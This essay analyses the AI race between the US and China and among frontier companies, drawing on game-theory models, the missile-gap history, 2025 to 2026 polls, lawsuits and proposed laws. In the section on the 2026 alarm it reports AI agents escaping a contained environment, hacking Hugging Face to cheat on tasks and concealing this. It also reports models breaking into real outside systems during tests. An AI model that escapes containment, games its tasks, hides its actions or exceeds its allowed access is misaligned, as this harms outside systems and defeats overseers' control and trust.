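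The resulting plan came out in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover. According to Lawfare, it opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and discouraging state laws on AI. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, applied the same reasoning to weapons. When he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

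The race described in the plan differs from the one that worried the Biden administration. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will gain economic and military benefits, so the plan aims to get other countries to use American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that artificial general intelligence is imminent a distraction. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China to stay ahead, while the Trump administration resumed sales of one Nvidia chip. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American hardware.

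Both could call their policy a way to win because "the race" can refer to several contests. A paper from RAND lists five: developing artificial general intelligence, gaining military power from AI, adopting it across the economy, dominating the world market and managing AI's risks. A country can lead in one and trail in another. A lead in developing artificial general intelligence might prove decisive, as perhaps might a lead in military power, but it is hard to see how a country could permanently win the adoption of AI.

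Transformer shows that companies used the race argument and often benefited from it, but this does not mean they invented it or that it is false. Governments had their own reasons to worry about China, and companies wanted different policies from them. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, for example, while Nvidia called the controls misguided. Transformer discloses that its main funder has also paid for some of the policy organisations it describes as influential.

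### How the claim can become true

Suppose two governments, A and B, are in the assurance game from earlier, with G = 1 and L = 5. Each prefers to go Slow if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to go Slow. Both put that chance at 70 percent, so both go Slow. Then advisers wrongly persuade A that B is probably racing. A now thinks B is only 40 percent likely to go Slow, so A goes Fast.

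B doesn't know why A changed course. It sees a rival removing safety rules and buying chips, so it goes Fast as well. The advisers were wrong when they spoke, but they can now point to B's programme as evidence that they were right, and A may never find out that B would have stayed Slow if A had.

A mistaken belief about the prize can have the same effect, even if A's opinion of B does not change. If advisers persuade A that lagging would mean a loss of 10 instead of 5, A needs to be about 78 percent sure that B will go Slow, so its estimate of 70 percent is no longer enough.

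False alarms about a rival's plans matter most in the middle of the scale, because at the utility end Slow is the better choice even if the rival is racing, and at the arms-race end both sides would race anyway. So anyone who thinks the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma has less reason to worry about race talk than someone who thinks they would both prefer to hold back.

Talk of a race can also make mistakes about a rival's intentions harder to correct. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US plan appeared. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI regulation with two Chinese scientists. If contact with the other side looks disloyal, each government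 loses a way to learn what the other intends.

A remark at a conference is weak evidence that an American document changed Chinese policy. Players' behaviour in the £2 race supports the mechanism a little better, since they tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. But they could see exactly what their rival had chosen, while governments have to guess what their rivals are doing.

### The missile gap

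In the late 1950s, the United States raced to catch up with a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. It expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles, when the real number was about four. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had added to the alarm in 1957. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from spy planes, but he could not publish them without revealing secret flights over Soviet territory.

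The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the error worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped that appearing strong would protect a country that was behind. A weak rival may therefore have reason to encourage talk of a race.

Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was ahead in missiles, but its build-up continued. It went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far more than the Soviet Union had at the time. Historians usually count this American superiority among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, partly in response to the American build-up. By about 1970 it had the large force that Americans had feared in 1960, with more intercontinental missiles than the United States. It would probably have built many of them anyway, so the scare does not explain the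 whole arms race.

The missile gap is only partly comparable to the AI race, because it was a mistake about what the Soviet Union had. China does have strong AI models, a few months behind the best American ones, and sceptics mostly dispute what its government is trying to achieve. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the race between the two countries for global dominance is largely a fiction, and the real race to artificial general intelligence is among American companies. Officials could settle the argument about missiles by counting them, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its owner is training a superintelligence or serving customers, so a mistaken belief about an AI race could last much longer.

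### When the race is real

Failing to notice a real race can also do harm. In the assurance game above, suppose A goes Slow because it hasn't noticed that B is racing. A gets 2 instead of 4, a loss of 2. If A instead races because of a false alarm and B follows, each gets 4 instead of 10, a loss of 6, so the false alarm is the worse mistake. But if L is 10, A loses 7 by missing a real race, since it gets −3 instead of 4, and still loses 6 from a false alarm. The closer AI is to the arms-race end of the scale, the stronger the case for acting on a warning that may be wrong.

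A rival may also keep going after a country drops out. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans were continuing in secret. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it could not prove this convincingly.

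*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone has artificial general intelligence. If uncertainty is the larger problem, more careful language would help only a little, because governments would still not know how close their rivals were or what those rivals planned to do.

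The leading AI companies are plainly trying to overtake one another, and Google would not have held back a new model just because OpenAI had stopped talking about a race. Critics of the race narrative can accept this. Their stronger argument is that a government should look for evidence that its rival is seeking a decisive lead before acting on that belief, because its response may persuade the rival to seek one.

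## What the public fears and how that fear reaches developers

In late September 2026, 77 percent of Americans thought AI companies should slow down or stop developing powerful systems, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People who agree on this can have different fears. Some worry that the leading developer will gain too much power, others that it will cause an accident or that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Many also worry that a foreign rival, usually China, will win.

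These fears lead to different demands. Someone who fears the leader's power might feel safer if its rivals caught up. Someone who fears an accident wants careless companies to be more careful, whether or not they are ahead. For someone who fears AI itself, holding back one company does little good if another takes its place. People whose main fear is China may want the American leader to go faster.

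### Distrust of AI companies

Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent said not at all, 29 percent said not so much, and only 3 percent said a lot. In July, 65 percent of people in closely contested congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23 percent viewed them favourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026). YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

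Distrust differs somewhat from fear of power. In the July survey, 65 percent agreed that AI chief executives belong to a "corrupt elite" that profits from harmful products and uses the money to manipulate politics. That statement combines several accusations, so it is unclear which of them respondents had in mind when they agreed. On a plainer question in April, Americans could choose up to three industries with too much influence over US politics. Thirty-four percent chose technology and AI companies, compared with 40 percent for oil and gas.

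None of the main polls of 2025 and 2026 measures whether people fear the leading AI developer more than its rivals. Pollsters ask about AI companies as a group. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from November, covers the heads of "major AI companies". The nearest substitute is the popularity of individual executives, which does not track whose company is ahead. Navigator Research found that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were both very unpopular in 2025, but the best models of late 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People also know both men for many things besides AI.

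Public fear of the leading developer would be hard to measure. That autumn, the lead changed hands so often that few people outside the industry could have said which company was ahead.

### Accidents and AI itself

Many more polls cover the danger of the technology. In the Quinnipiac survey, 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll from the same month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

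More people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. More careful training might keep an AI from acting on its own, but a criminal could still misuse an open-weight model.

Polls rarely separate fear of a company's carelessness from fear of AI in general. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A respondent could have this worry because they think the companies are careless or because they think no amount of care would be enough.

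*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, but trust in technology firms had no significant link with support. This suggests that a company could become much better liked without reducing the demand for rules. The finding is only a correlation, though, and people may call AI risky because they already want the government to regulate it.

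### How much support there is for slowing down

The share of Americans who want slower AI development depends on the choices pollsters offer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The share saying too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

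International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing development would be good, while 13 percent said it would be bad. The remaining third were unsure or did not answer. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose slowing down while 30 percent chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

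Surveys by campaign groups show stronger support for drastic measures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove it is safe to continue. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Both groups want such policies and chose the survey questions. Independent polls show similar support for standards, but not for a pause. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

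### Whether mentioning China changes the answer

Americans would like their country to lead in AI, but most do not put it first. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The combined 77 percent is close to the 79 percent who told Gallup in 2025 that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

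Many people are also wrong about who is ahead. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent thought the United States was, although the best American models were a few months ahead. Some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories. Even so, when a politician warns that the United States could lose its lead, many listeners think China is already ahead.

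Several pollsters have made people weigh safety against the race. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll of registered voters. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Reuters/Ipsos and Politico asked similar questions in September 2026:

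| Poll | Trade-off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development, or keeping the US ahead | 73% to 23% for safety |
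| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk, and perhaps falling behind | Divided |

Respondents to the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos questions could favour a careful approach and still expect the United States to win. Politico mentioned that the country might lose, and opinion was divided. Change Research mentioned this too but still found a majority for stricter rules, as it had in a similar survey in March 2025. People may find it easier to accept rules that could put their country's lead at risk than to accept a slowdown, which sounds like giving up the lead.

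An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, comes closest to an experiment because it asked voters the same question twice. At first, 19 percent preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent did, though half still preferred limits. The increase suggests that talk of China reduces support for caution. But everyone saw the same message, so some people may have changed their answer simply because they guessed from the second question what the pollster expected. None of these pollsters showed the message to only a random half of the sample, which would have been a better experiment.

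### The alarm of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The agents had broken out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed what they were doing. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists the hack as one of three causes of the shift in public debate. The others were an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get its model Claude to help with research relevant to bioweapons, and accumulating warnings from scientists.

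Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Anyone who followed the news could see that the problem was not limited to one careless developer or to the leading one.

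On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

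The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread's views at 169 million within five days, 28 times as many as the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI received. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that his forecast is right.

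The alarm seems to have changed public opinion less than the headlines suggested. In May, before any of these incidents, 71 percent of Americans said that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC found 64 percent in September, although the two polls had different designs. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose by only three points in a month, to 39 percent. By early October opinion had recovered a little. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46 percent favourable to AI and 45 percent unfavourable, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier.

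Politicians and company leaders changed their positions more than the public did. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing in mid-September. Within a day of an essay by Amodei, the heads of the other leading American developers also supported a slowdown. Millions of Americans had wanted one for months but had no incident or famous resignation to point to.

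### Customers and staff

Fear affects the race only if it changes what developers gain or lose. A penalty on one company may send its business to a rival, while a penalty on every developer that races gives all of them a reason to slow down.

Customers have so far punished hardly any AI developers. In a Navigator survey from December 2025, 70 percent of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI, but 77 percent used it and about half used it every week. Frontier companies' revenue kept growing rapidly in 2026. If customers did leave a company after an accident, most would probably switch to another frontier developer, because they would still want a good model. A boycott would then cost the careless company money without slowing the field.

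Local opposition to data centres affects developers more evenly. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72 percent of Americans would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65 percent in March. All frontier developers need computing power, but those that still have to build or rent more would suffer most. Electricity prices also account for much of the opposition, so it could weaken if they fell, even if AI became more dangerous.

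Staff can do more damage, because a frontier company depends on a few researchers. Coxon criticised both of his former employers, but only Anthropic lost a researcher when he resigned. A company that hires people who worry about safety is more exposed to such protests than one that avoids hiring them. If worried researchers move to a more careful rival, their old employer loses staff because of its recklessness. If they leave the industry altogether, the companies where safety had the most support may lose the most.

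### Investors and planned share sales

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. If OpenAI delays and Anthropic doesn't, only OpenAI has to wait for the new money. Anthropic was still filing documents for its own sale in November.

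Investors reacted to the calls for a slowdown by selling AI stocks. Martin considers this sell-off a strong incentive against slowing down, even for leaders who think they should. Shareholders would lose profits if their company held back, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who own no shares. Public fear could reach investors through lawsuits, new laws or lost customers, but investors who think those are unlikely will prefer the faster company.

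Governments also have reason to worry about falling share prices. According to Martin, spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a decision by the leading companies to slow down would affect the whole economy.

### Lawsuits over harm and danger

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

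These cases single out OpenAI for its conduct towards consumers. A company could face many such suits with an old model, or none with the best model in the world if it sold only to businesses. OpenAI could address most of the complaints by changing how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable users, without slowing its research. If the states win, other developers will probably add protections to avoid similar suits, but they will have little reason to race less.

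On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to try to stop the AI race. They want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order against all five would leave none of them with an advantage over the others, though Chinese developers could continue.

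The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If such warnings can be used as evidence against their companies, lawyers may advise executives to say less about the dangers, and the public would then know less about them.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to every large frontier developer, whichever is ahead. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according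 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The autumn alarm can't explain these laws, because legislators in California and New York passed theirs in 2025 and the governor of Illinois signed his state's law in July 2026. General unease about AI probably helped. In March 2026, 74 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

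The fines alone will not deter a frontier developer. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and far less for the leaders. Publicity is likely to matter more, but it may hurt the more careful company, because a developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them all will appear more dangerous than one that hardly looks. Audits would reduce this problem if auditors could check for incidents that a company had missed or hidden.

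### Three federal proposals

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

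All three would bind every frontier developer in the American market, but not equally. The leader reaches each new level of capability first, so it would be the first to wait for approval under the MONITOR Act. A follower could use the wait to catch up, and would later face a regulator that already knew how to test such a model. But the leader might still use the unreleased model for its own research, so the delay could reduce its sales without slowing its progress much.

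The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would cost the most for the developer whose models did the most harm, wherever it stood in the race. A limit on the growth of capabilities could hurt followers more than the leader if it capped each company's yearly improvement, because a company that was behind could never catch up by improving faster. If the limit instead capped the most capable model anyone could build, only the companies at the front would have to slow down, and their lead would shrink.

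These proposals have public support, but getting them into law has not been easy. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, and trust was otherwise split almost evenly between the parties. Because of China, President Trump opposes slowing development. On 29 September he announced an agreement under which AI executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party assessments of their models, in place of new federal rules. Such measures do little to restrain companies that don't follow them.

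### Fear as a benefit to companies

Some critics think AI companies profit from being feared. Saying that a product could destroy humanity makes it seem very powerful, which helps attract customers, and investors before a share sale. Fear can also build support for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents the Politico poll as a sign that the public believes what AI leaders say about their own technology.

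American companies have long used fear of a foreign rival to argue for lighter regulation, and such fear may help Chinese companies too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European competitors.

But warnings about extinction worked poorly as publicity in 2026. AI stocks fell, OpenAI delayed its share sale, three quarters of Americans distrusted the industry's leaders, and five companies had to defend themselves in court over their own statements. The theory that the warnings are publicity also doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or the real break-ins by AI models. A company may sincerely believe in a danger and still benefit from it.

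The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss, but readers can test it by looking at which companies a rule would burden. A rule giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models would mainly burden the companies at the frontier, including any leader that asks for it. New York's revenue threshold spares start-ups, so it gives large developers little protection from new competitors. A licence required of developers of every size would protect them much more.

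## How rivals respond to a leader they fear

A developer that fears the leading company can race harder, join other companies against it, ask the government to restrain it, or negotiate limits on both companies. People without a company can found a competitor. Racing harder and founding competitors both intensify the race. The other responses could slow it, but they depend on partners, a government or the leader itself.

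States face a similar choice when one of them becomes dangerous, and political scientists have studied it for much longer.

### Why states combine against a threat

An older theory holds that states form alliances against whichever state is strongest. As a graduate student, Stephen Walt noticed that the Cold War did not fit this theory. The United States was by far the most powerful country, but it had rich and powerful allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain, while most of the Soviet Union's allies were weak. If states feared power alone, Walt says in Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), they should have allied against the United States.

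In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt argued that states ally against the greatest threat, which depends on a state's power, how close it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was close to Europe and Japan, and its army looked built for conquest. This balance-of-threat theory also fits Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO after Russia, though weaker than the Soviet Union had been, began to look more dangerous.

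Walt found that states side with a threatening power much less often than they resist it. A leader that shows off its strength to discourage its rivals may therefore unite them against it. The theory's weak point is that perceived intentions are hard to measure separately from the alliances they are meant to explain. Once a coalition has formed, researchers can easily conclude that its target must have looked threatening.

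### Leaving the work to others

States that fear the same rival may still do little about it. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this buck-passing. Before the First World War, the great powers made the opposite mistake and followed their allies into war.

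Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to leaders' beliefs about attack and defence. In 1914 leaders thought attacking was easy, so an ally left alone might quickly collapse. In the 1930s they thought defence was strong and an ally could hold out for some time. They were wrong both times. If the same logic holds for AI, developers that expect a lead to become decisive within months have reason to act together at once. Those that expect to catch up can leave the lobbying and lawsuits to others.

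Cost is another reason to wait. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that alliances spend too little on their common purpose and that the larger members pay more than their share. Suppose three companies would all benefit from an inspection scheme that costs 6. If it is worth 8 to the largest company and 3 to each of the others, the largest will pay for it alone. If it is worth 5, 5 and 4, no company will pay for it alone, although the total benefit is 14 in both cases. Olson and Zeckhauser found support for their theory in NATO. Zeckhauser later gave the oil cartel OPEC as a commercial example. When OPEC cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia, its biggest producer, bore the heaviest burden.

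### Where companies differ from states

Walt's theory starts from the fact that no government protects states from each other, whereas a weak company can go to court or to a regulator. Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its founding mission.

States may form alliances as they like, but governments also restrict the alliances that companies can make. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on the pace of development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

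AI capability is also harder to combine than military strength. Two armies can attack an enemy from two sides, but companies with second-best models can't produce the best one together unless they pool their chips, staff or methods. The surest way to do that is a merger. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in late 2023, some directors spoke briefly with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies under his leadership. The board soon dropped the idea, but many OpenAI employees were furious when they heard about it.

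Rival companies can also profit from each other. Google competes with Anthropic but sells access to Anthropic's models and takes part of the revenue. New rivals are also easier to create among companies than among states, since a dozen unhappy researchers can start an AI company but hardly any group can build a new great power. This last difference has mattered most so far, because fear of a leader led to the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

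### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection that came out through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

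OpenAI's founders feared Google's intentions as well as its strength, as Walt's theory would predict. In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would make it very bad if DeepMind won. In court in April 2026, he traced OpenAI's founding to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", according to Fortune (2026). Both accounts indicate that he feared Google, but the email is better evidence because Musk had an interest in how the jury saw that history.

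Fear of Google first led OpenAI's founders to create an open nonprofit, then gave OpenAI reasons to become more commercial and less open. The founders wanted to spread AI technology, and one of them, Greg Brockman, wrote in 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. But to be a counterweight, OpenAI had to keep up with Google, and that took money. By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on a path to "certain failure" and suggested a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher, warned him that publishing research without the means to compete might even help Google, which could copy the results and run them at a larger scale. Musk left the board that February, and Altman began planning a way to take money from large companies.

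The founders also came to fear one another. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". All of them worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one, but the control Musk was asking for would have let him become a dictator too. Founding a competitor can therefore shift the fear to a new company without reducing it.

### Anthropic and the fear of OpenAI

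Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. They left only partly over safety. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, they had also fought for years over power and credit at OpenAI. For example, Amodei wanted to keep Brockman away from the language models, and was angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he distinguished companies that sell products from those that work for the public good, and wrote that the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

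Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 but at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for its own chat assistant. According to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and told his staff to get a competing product out as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later. Anthropic's restraint had not reassured OpenAI, which reacted to what Anthropic might release next.

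OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed each other's successes. In late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early results, and after Anthropic's coding tool became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models.

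The ChatGPT episode is good evidence that a new competitor can speed up an existing company, but it's harder to say whether the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic made AI more dangerous overall. Without them, Google might have moved more slowly. It might also have ended up with the unchecked power that OpenAI's founders feared, and there would have been one fewer frontier developer with safety as its stated purpose. Both groups of founders expected that a more careful company would need to be at the frontier to have any influence, which means that even the careful company has to keep pace.

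### American rivals against a common outsider

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If one company spots a suspicious pattern of questions, the others can look for it too.

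The Chinese companies were some months behind, so the American companies had not combined against the strongest developer. Balance-of-threat theory would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that copying hurt all three businesses. Cooperation was also easy because none of them had to slow down or trust the others with its best methods, and a company that contributed nothing would have gained little advantage over the rest.

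Working together against an outsider may give rivals practice in cooperating, but it doesn't make the overall race less intense. If the effort succeeds, it extends the American lead, and Chinese developers may respond by investing more in their own research.

### Five factors that make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, names five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. They help to explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on distillation long before they could agree on a slower pace:

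| Factor | Meaning | Sharing information on distillation | Slowing down together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to cooperate | Little trust needed | A lot of trust needed |
| Shared upside | Joint cooperation is valuable | Better protection for every model | Fewer accidents |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | Some staff time | Possibly the lead |
| Low advantage | Exploiting the others gains little | Almost nothing to gain | Possibly the lead |
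| Shared downside | Joint failure is bad for everyone | More copying | More accidents |

Exposure is a real problem for AI companies, which can lose business to a rival by holding back. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled it a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

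OpenAI took a risk when it delayed its share sale over safety concerns. Curry (2026) notes in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that this may have given Anthropic more room for its own listing. Giving up early access to the money could show other developers that OpenAI was serious about safety. But its finance chief had already doubted that the company could be ready in time, so rivals had reason to wonder how much it was giving up.

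A company that visibly trusts another gives it a reason to do the same, so trust can build on itself. Distrust spreads in the same way. At a summit in India in February 2026, the prime minister asked the technology executives to join hands, and Altman and Amodei, who were next to each other, would not. A few weeks later, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to his staff. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends some forgiveness, so that one mistake or misunderstanding does not start a lasting feud.

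In the two-developer game, trust is the probability p that the rival goes Slow, and the other four factors are the four payoffs. Slow is the better choice when

p(d − G) > (1 − p)(L + d − D).

At the arms-race end, where G = L = 10, d = 3 and D = 6, no amount of trust is enough, so at least one of the payoffs has to change.

### Penalties and shared risk

Suppose a developer that races alone incurs a penalty of 8. Its payoff falls from 17 to 9, which is less than the 10 it gets if both go Slow. Against a Fast rival, going Fast is still better, with a payoff of 4 rather than −3. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but Slow is the better choice only for a developer that is more than 87.5 percent sure its rival will also go Slow. A reward of 8 for each developer when both go Slow would have the same effect.

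If the penalty applies to every developer that chooses Fast, two developers that both choose Fast get −4 each instead of 4. Choosing Slow against a Fast rival gives −3, which is slightly better, so Slow is now the best choice whatever the rival does.

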